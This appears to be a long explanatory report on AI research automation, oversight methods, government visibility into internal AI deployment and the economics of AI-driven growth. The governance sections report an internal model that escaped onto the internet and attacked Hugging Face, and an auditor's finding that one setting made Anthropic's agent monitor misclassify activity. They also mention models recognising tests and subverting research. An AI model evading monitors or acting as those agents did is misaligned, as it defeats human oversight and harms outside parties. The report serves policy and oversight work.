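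Evidence is mixed on whether using different models reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, shared more errors than other models did. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from one company. The first result comes partly from multiple-choice questions and the second from judgements about which of two responses is better, so using different models may help more on some tasks than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

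The trend is also discouraging, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Using different models can still help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of mixed AI models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model became slightly less accurate. A company should use different models but shouldn't count their agreement as several independent opinions.

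Spot checks by people avoid the blind spots that AI systems share, at least where people can recognise the fault. They are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output if one in a hundred is faulty, but only about a 3% chance if one in ten thousand is. A rare fault could still be serious, especially if it appears only in unusual situations.

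Overseers can also use tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems research problems that scientists solved after the models' training data ended, or having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Such tests measure how often a combination of people and AI catches a known kind of mistake, and a company could repeat them with every new model. But testers can hide only errors that they know how to make, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence about an overseer than failing them.

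### Rules that don't depend on full comprehension

Lawmakers could still decide who is responsible for work that no one fully understands. The National Law Review article points to American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. These firms must name the people who supervise their automated systems, and they can't escape liability by blaming the software when a trading algorithm malfunctions. An AI developer could likewise make a senior person responsible for a highly autonomous system, and give that person written procedures for monitoring it and the authority to pause it.

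The named person who signs wouldn't have to understand every line of code, but would need to know enough about the system's abilities to judge when to stop it. The rule gives that person a strong reason to ask questions before signing. It works less well if the company is in a race and the person isn't really free to refuse, because the company then has someone to blame without being any safer. Financial penalties also come after the harm, so they are weak protection against harm that nobody can undo.

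Before a decision is made, the developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in some hazardous industries already do this. Regulators can then question the argument's assumptions without repeating the research. Safety cases are vulnerable to shared assumptions, so Bowkis and colleagues point to methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A developer could also list the findings that would make it withdraw the case, so that reviewers know what to look for. The rule has to cover cases where reviewers can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. The cautious option is to keep the system at its current stage until they can.

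The third option is to reserve some decisions for people. The National Law Review article suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. The experiments suggest reserving two more decisions. People should choose the tests that define success, because a flaw in an AI-designed test would carry over into all the work that relies on it. People should also approve any change to the systems that monitor AI agents. These decisions are few enough for a company to spend days on each. A rule could also include the AI Act's requirement that two competent people independently confirm the result.

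Such limits would slow a company down, and a required signature can become a formality, as it has for many software changes. One safeguard is to give signers the kind of unaided comprehension test that Bodkin and colleagues propose, and to ask them what evidence would have made them refuse. Signers could explain a decision to train a successor even if they couldn't explain every experiment behind it.

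## What can governments see inside AI companies, and what should they require?

Governments know little about the AI R&D inside frontier developers beyond what the companies publish voluntarily and the summaries that a few laws require. Most rules take effect when a company releases a model, by which time the company may have used it for months to help build the next one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do cover this internal use, but neither gives officials an independent way to check what a company tells them. Two proposals would help: regular company reports on a short list of indicators, and embedded auditors (independent examiners who work inside the company) to check those reports. Nuclear and banking regulators have used resident examiners for decades, though they have still missed serious problems.

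### Why rules tied to release miss internal deployment

Governments usually check a product when it goes on sale. That works for cars, because a new car can't hurt many people before then. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this timing suits frontier AI less well, because a model that never leaves the company can still write code, analyse private data and help train its successor. In a report for the Georgetown research group CSET, Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them.

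The version that staff use may also have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. Internally, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may have permission to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, treats this as an existing security problem. AI research agents have a trusted insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future AI systems, for example by altering the next model's training data.

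When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it even without the company's help, because users complain, researchers run tests and rivals make comparisons. A model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to models that leave the developer's hands. A company could therefore break the rules with an internal model for years before anyone found out.

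Internal models also change constantly. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then gives it new tools and trains it further on the company's own code in February. By March, the model may be able to do things that nobody has assessed. California, New York and the EU expect companies to report significant changes, but largely let them decide which changes are significant. A series of changes that each look minor might together make a model much more capable.

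### Which figures companies could report

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting in the AI industry on how much research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on automation, but each company chose its own measures and neither is required to keep tracking them.

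In their September paper, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments require frontier developers to report the extent of AI R&D automation, the pace of AI progress, the division of research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Six months earlier, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) described 14 possible indicators and the weaknesses of each. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) added questions about how long internal models run without human direction and how they differ from public ones. The table lists the proposals that would give governments the most information.

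| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used by internal AI agents | Whether AI systems are taking over research work | The company labels agents' work as ordinary experiments |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether the company is paying for machines in place of researchers | The share also rises when chips cost more or a training run is unusually large |
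| AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run | Whether people still make the main choices | Managers describe a recommendation they simply accepted as background analysis |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | A company with weak detection or a narrow definition reports few attempts |
| Actions that AI systems may take without approval | How much damage an error could do before a person sees it | The rules require approval, but staff give it without looking |
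| Defects in AI-written work, by level of review | Whether human review catches errors | Undiscovered defects don't count, and a quick glance may count as review |
| Gap between internal and public models | How far outsiders' knowledge lags behind | The company picks tests on which both models already score near the maximum |

Indicators are more useful in combination. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing in one year, then $1 billion and $9 billion in the next. Computing's share of this spending rises from 75% to 90%. This could mean that AI agents now do work the company would once have hired people to do, or only that it paid for a larger training run. If the agents' share of the computing power also rose from 5% to 30%, automation is the more likely explanation.

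In their March paper, Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate its automation figures because it fears government intervention. A company looking for investors might exaggerate them. Outside organisations could help by running staff surveys to a common standard and checking the records behind the figures.

Even honestly reported figures could arrive too late, because many of these indicators measure automation that has already happened. Automating the last task people still do, such as choosing research directions, might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the reported share of automated work.

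Publishing the figures is also risky, because if one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal agents, its rivals may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only a rough summary and give the details to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. Governments could also publish totals for the whole industry, but these wouldn't show if one company was pulling ahead.

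IFP, an American think tank, agrees that most of this information would be useful but wants companies to share it voluntarily. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, including incident reports and the written principles that companies train their models to follow. One of its general aims is to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. One reason not to rely on voluntary publication alone is that companies have always been free to fill the gaps that Sarma and colleagues describe, and those with alarming figures have the least incentive to publish them.

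### Which rules reach internal deployment

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send a confidential summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services about every three months. Kwon and Casper point out that a company must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but that the law doesn't define "extensively". The state receives only the summaries, not the test results behind them.

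New York's RAISE Act has provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to register, so officials will know which companies to ask for information. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Yet IFP says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

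In the EU, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most internal models in regular use, because it also applies when a company puts an AI system into service for itself, but nobody has tested that interpretation.

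Illinois' SB 315 does more to check what companies say, by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor can examine internal deployment to the extent that those rules and the company's framework cover it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the law among the regulatory requirements that involve outside evaluators.

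California has also begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them. The two laws could make audits more trustworthy, but registering auditors doesn't by itself give them access to a company's internal models.

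President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All three could deal with internal deployment, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that leaves internal deployment out faces no penalty.

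Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate AI R&D. The government would then not have to wait for an accident or a release to learn of that ability.

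Officials may learn of a hidden problem only if an employee tells them. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer with other duties who notices a problem may fall outside that group. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report AI security flaws or risks to public safety.

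Even with good legal protection, whistleblowing depends on an employee recognising the problem, understanding why a regulator would care and being willing to risk a career. Automation weakens this safeguard because fewer people take part in the work and see what happens.

### Auditors who work inside the company

The first trial of embedded auditing at a frontier developer took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. He found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made it much less likely to monitor that agent. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model over the internet would have had little chance of finding it.

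The second trial was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. It was more limited because the investigators couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Both pledges would give outsiders a more direct view of internal deployment than any of the laws do, since the evaluators would work among the people and systems involved. But no law prevents either company from choosing a sympathetic evaluator, narrowing the access or ending the arrangement.

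Anthropic heavily redacted METR's later assessment of its research pace, which shows why the terms of an audit matter. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right to redact sensitive information, under which the auditor keeps editorial control and states whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also want auditors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to stay permanently, and to publish a detailed report at least every three months. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if nobody resolved them, to the government.

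Nuclear regulators already use full-time inspectors with legal powers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors observe daily operations and check that the plant follows the rules, and Kwon and Casper add that inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. The commission normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

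Federal examiners also work inside the largest American banks. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Some senior examiners must wait a year after leaving their jobs before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Neither system has prevented serious failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have caught the problem, but that its inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information.

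Ten years after that discovery, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades while federal examiners were working inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that its regulator had been too slow to challenge it. These cases show that resident examiners need information that doesn't come through the company's own reports. The failures alone don't show that such examiners are useless, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

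A subtler danger is regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to share the outlook of the firm they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that the New York Fed's staff were too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up.

AI auditors could be even more vulnerable to capture. Their field is small, and many experts in it own shares in frontier developers, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. They also have no legal right to enter a company, so a company might not invite a harsh critic back. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can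 join a company they have examined, and limits on selling that company other services.

Rotation would help too, but an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems well enough to find flaws like the one at Anthropic. Replacing one member of a team at a time would keep some of that knowledge while bringing in people with no ties to the company's staff. A government could also send its own people. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to be able to place staff inside frontier developers.

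### Trade secrets, security and burden

An auditor who sits among researchers will overhear things that have nothing to do with the audit. Other fields limit what an examiner can take away. In American patent cases, experts may have to read a company's source code on a secure computer, without taking copies, while someone logs each visit. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not change them. A waiting period before auditors could join a rival would add protection. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's own employees may be able to join a competitor directly, so an auditor under such restrictions could in some ways be less of a risk.

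*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests another safeguard, in which an AI tool would read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. They would see fewer secrets, but they would have to make sure the tool had examined everything and that nobody had tricked it.

Security is a weaker objection to on-site auditing than to remote auditing. Remote auditors may need credentials sent over the internet, where an attacker could steal them. On site, the company can provide the computers and control what leaves the building. Publishing details of safeguards is more dangerous, because attackers or misaligned models could learn how to evade them. Companies can reasonably keep such details out of public reports while still showing them to an auditor.

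Audits can also create legal risks for the companies that undergo them. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. When audits are voluntary, a developer that invites auditors accepts a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Requiring audits of every large developer by law would remove that advantage.

Audits take staff time as well, though much of the preparation resembles what a company does for any new employee. The greater burden may fall on the auditors, since few organisations have the necessary skills, and those that do might have to give up other work, such as testing models before release. Failures are expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", although nobody knows whether an embedded auditor would have prevented it.

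### Can officials write good rules yet?

The policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in February 2026 that he doesn't believe officials could write standards that would improve how companies develop frontier AI. He thinks trying would probably make safety and security worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and desirable.

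Ball nonetheless wants outsiders to check what companies say. He compares SB 53 and RAISE to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts without anyone auditing them. Public companies in the United States pay private auditors, who follow standards set by a private body that a federal regulator oversees. By his rough calculation, the audit fees average less than 0.1% of a company's revenue. Auditors could likewise check whether an AI developer follows its own published safety plan. Without them, such disputes play out on the internet, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex soon after SB 53 took effect. Illinois' annual audit comes close to what he proposes.

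His doubt is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which could be out of date within months. It is a much weaker objection to required reporting, because officials can ask how much computing power AI agents use without knowing how much they should use.

His own remedy also has a gap, because a company can follow a poor plan perfectly. A developer might promise to review every alarm about its agents within a week, and an auditor could confirm that it always does. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped by the end of the second day, so such a review could come too late. Auditors therefore also need to be free to report that a plan is too weak, even when the company has kept to it.

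## How large could the economic effects be, and how soon?

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic growth in the United States has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. Estimates of how AI could change this range from adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to raising growth above 30% a year. They differ mostly because of their assumptions about how much work machines will eventually do and how much the tasks left to people will limit growth. American productivity is currently growing at about 2% a year, so the boom has not started, but in several models that end in a boom, decades of ordinary growth come first.

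### A workforce that grows with investment

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth of 30% or more a year "explosive". An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. They think there is about an even chance that AI will cause widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century, but they warn against putting much confidence in that estimate.

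Labour normally limits growth because a country can buy more machines but not more workers, and each extra machine adds less output when there are too few people to run them all. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, investment would increase the supply of labour as well as the number of machines.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), set out what follows. Once machines do every task in production, output (Y) equals the stock of machines (K) multiplied by what each unit of machinery produces in a year (A), and

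growth rate of Y = g + s·A − δ

Here g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose A is 0.5, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05). If inventions double A to 1, the stock grows by 15% a year, even though people still invest 20% of output. As long as A keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. If machines also do all the inventing, the equations give infinite output at a finite date, as the simple formula for AI software does, but no real economy could produce infinite output.

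Erdil and Besiroglu show that the argument doesn't depend on such strong assumptions. They cite an estimate that, for the whole American economy, each doubling of research has produced only about 0.32 doublings of productivity. Progress in AI software would accelerate by itself only if that ratio were above 1. But in a fully automated economy, the machines and AI workers multiply too, so growth would accelerate even with a ratio of 0.32 if doubling them raised output by about 60% or more.

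They also calculate how fast output could grow without new inventions. If the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations a second, and AI software is as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Output could then grow by more than 30% a year if people invested about 20% of it. The required share rises to 40% if about a third of the hardware wears out each year. If the brain does ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though the price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

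More workers also don't automatically make people richer. If a country doubles its people and machines, it produces twice as much, but each person has the same as before. AI workers would have to supply the existing population with more and better things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't speed up invention. They reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

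### Where the 18% comes from

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the years before full automation. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks, so the outcome depends on how many very hard tasks there are. The paper simulates four cases.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
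|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a few at a time | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

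Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual, and eventually by 18% a year once machines can do everything. The 18% follows from assumed values: (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18. Here 0.5 is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, 0.1 is the share that wears out each year, 0.04 is people's impatience to spend, and 2 measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time.

With those values, people invest 56% of the economy's output, while rich countries invest closer to 20%. At 20%, investment in the same machines would barely replace what wears out each year, and growth would fade towards zero. So the 18% depends on a very large rise in saving as well as on AI, though cheaper or more productive machines would reduce the saving required.

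### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. To get this figure, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected tasks that make up 5% of costs and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65%.

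Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high. The early studies of AI at work looked at tasks that are easy to learn, whereas later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used similar methods but questioned some of Acemoglu's choices, and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, ten times his estimate.

Acemoglu could be right, and so could Korinek and Suh, because they are answering different questions. Acemoglu estimates what AI with roughly today's effects would do to existing work within a decade, while Korinek and Suh assume that machines eventually do everything. Acemoglu's multiplication works for modest changes in a small part of the economy, but not when nearly all of the economy is automated. His estimate also leaves out any speedup in science.

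### The slow half of the economy

Between those extremes, much depends on whether plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, tasks complement each other and all of them are essential, just as a hospital with unlimited free scans still needs nurses.

Take an economy with two equally important halves and an elasticity of 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are what each half produces, total output is

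Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

This is also the formula for the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal distance. Someone who drives both legs at 50 km/h averages 50 km/h. If the first leg took no time at all, the average would rise only to 100 km/h, because the second leg would take just as long as before. In the same way, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. If the workers from the automated half then move to the other half and double what it produces, output quadruples.

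Both results depend heavily on the elasticity and on the share of tasks that machines take over. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when machines are infinitely productive at their tasks, using formulas from Erdil and Besiroglu and from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

| Elasticity | Half automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
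|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The higher range describes how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which isn't quite the same as how easily one task replaces another. This uncertainty matters more than almost anything else in the table.

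Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. All of these estimates assume that workers don't move to other work.

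Automating more of the remaining tasks would loosen the limit most, as the right-hand columns show. Moving workers would help too, but retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time. People might also get better at the tasks they keep, or customers might switch to products that need less human work, which would raise the elasticity.

A large gain can also come slowly. Output grows by 15% a year if it quadruples in ten years, but by 3.5% a year if it takes 40 years to quadruple.

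### How quickly the weak links could go

Jones and Tonetti try to learn from history how fast automation removes "weak links", their term for the tasks that hold back the rest. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs, so shifting tasks from people to machines raises productivity growth. The data on which tasks firms had automated and when are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to produce them, and they describe this measurement as "heroic".

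Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that case becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. If such tasks exist, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

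The paper is labeled preliminary, with a warning that its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, already quotes 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and found much of the talk sensible, but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen much sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

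The slower projection depends on the assumption that AI will take over tasks at roughly the pace of earlier machines. We can't test that assumption from economic history alone, because the pace depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI research accelerated, AI might take over office work much sooner than the projection implies. It still couldn't take over work that needs robots until factories had built them.

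Jones and Tonetti ran the slower projection three times, with machines eventually doing every task, with people always keeping some, and with an intermediate case. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion much later, though decent evidence against one that has already begun.

### What the figures look like in 2026

Labour productivity in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity rose 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

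That improvement of 0.7 points happens to match Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI. But the period it covers includes three years before ChatGPT came out and a pandemic that closed many low-productivity businesses. The timing since then doesn't fit well either. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) show productivity growth slowing from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI use spread. The United States is also well below the path it would follow if the whole economy behaved like the computer industry.

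Most American firms don't use AI yet, but the share that do is growing fast. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a Census survey. This share shows little about how heavily firms use AI, since a firm where one person drafts emails with it can count the same as one where agents handle most customer requests.

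Software shows how a weak link can limit the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, test it and persuade people to use it. Download counts would miss programs that firms write for their own use, so the benefit could be larger than they suggest.

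Investment looks much more like a boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. That equals a little over 2% of American GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad or on imported chips. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect. Even if they turn out to be wrong, it can raise growth for a few years, because a data centre built in the United States adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it.

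The clearest warning about jobs concerns early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and broader figures are consistent with that. The Tribune reports that layoffs in September held steady at 1.6 million and job openings stood at 7.5 million.

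AI may not be the only cause of the employment gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and many of the exposed jobs are in those companies. A firm that stops hiring hurts newcomers first, whatever its reason. Comparing similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI would help, because interest rates would be a poor explanation for a gap that appeared only among the adopters. The gap would also overstate the harm if young people had moved into less exposed jobs, because their new jobs would raise employment in the comparison group.

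### Wages and labour's share of income

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also crowds displaced workers into the fewer tasks that remain, which lowers wages. Wages keep rising if people build new machines fast enough to keep labour scarce. Korinek's later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and notes that wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated.

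Labour can stop being scarce well before full automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines do 61% of tasks at the start. With the initial stock of capital, labour stops being scarce when machines do about 82%, and this threshold rises as capital builds up. Past the threshold, a worker earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job. With the values Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls to almost two-thirds below its starting level, while total output continues to grow.

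Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh assume that land, minerals and similar inputs receive a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual case. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks are always left for people. But workers could do better if society chose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

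Aghion and colleagues reach a more hopeful result. In one of their simulations, labour still receives about two-thirds of income even when machines do almost everything. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on goods and services that are not automated, much as households in rich countries spend little of their income on food now that machines do most of the farm work. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, labour's share can stay near its present level, fall to zero or rise towards 100%. It falls to zero, and growth explodes, when machines eventually do everything. It approaches 100%, and growth ends up slow, when people keep some essential tasks for good.

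In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, productivity had risen 2.1%, while hourly pay had risen only 1.0% after inflation. AI may be contributing, since one would expect labour's share to fall if machines were replacing workers. But it can't be the whole explanation, and may be a small part of it, because the share has been falling since about 2000, long before firms used language models.

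### Interest rates and asset prices

Very fast growth would probably raise interest rates. Companies would compete for money to build machines that paid for themselves within a few years, while people who expected to be much richer soon would have less reason to save. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return that savers require is 4% plus twice the growth rate, or 8% when the economy grows by 2% and 40% when it grows by 18%. Both levels depend on the values Korinek and Suh chose, and the size of the rise is more informative than either level.

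Existing bonds would lose much of their value. A bond that pays $100 a year forever is worth $1,250 at an interest rate of 8%, and $250 at 40%. Share prices are harder to predict, because profits would grow faster but investors would discount them more heavily. A company that will earn $100 next year, and whose profits then grow with the economy, is worth about $1,670 in the slow case (100 ÷ 0.06) and about $450 in the fast one (100 ÷ 0.22). Its share price could therefore fall during a boom, unless the boom immediately raised its profits.

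Owners of scarce resources would gain the most. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, which may take a long time, and ordinary returns after that. Nobody can create more land or mineral deposits, so their owners could keep gaining as output grew.

Investors who expected rapid growth would demand higher long-term interest rates before it arrived, so a rise in those rates could be an early sign of it. But heavy government borrowing or fear of inflation can also raise them.

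### Why official statistics might register it late

Statisticians revise productivity figures for years after publishing them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. In March 2026 it cut its count of hours worked for six earlier quarters, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That correction is about three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu expects from AI, so if he is right, the effect may never be visible in these figures. Even an extra percentage point of growth a year could take several years to distinguish from normal variation.

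Firms may also pay for AI well before they benefit from it. A company that spends a year reorganising its work and retraining its staff bears those costs before its output rises, so its measured productivity can fall at first.

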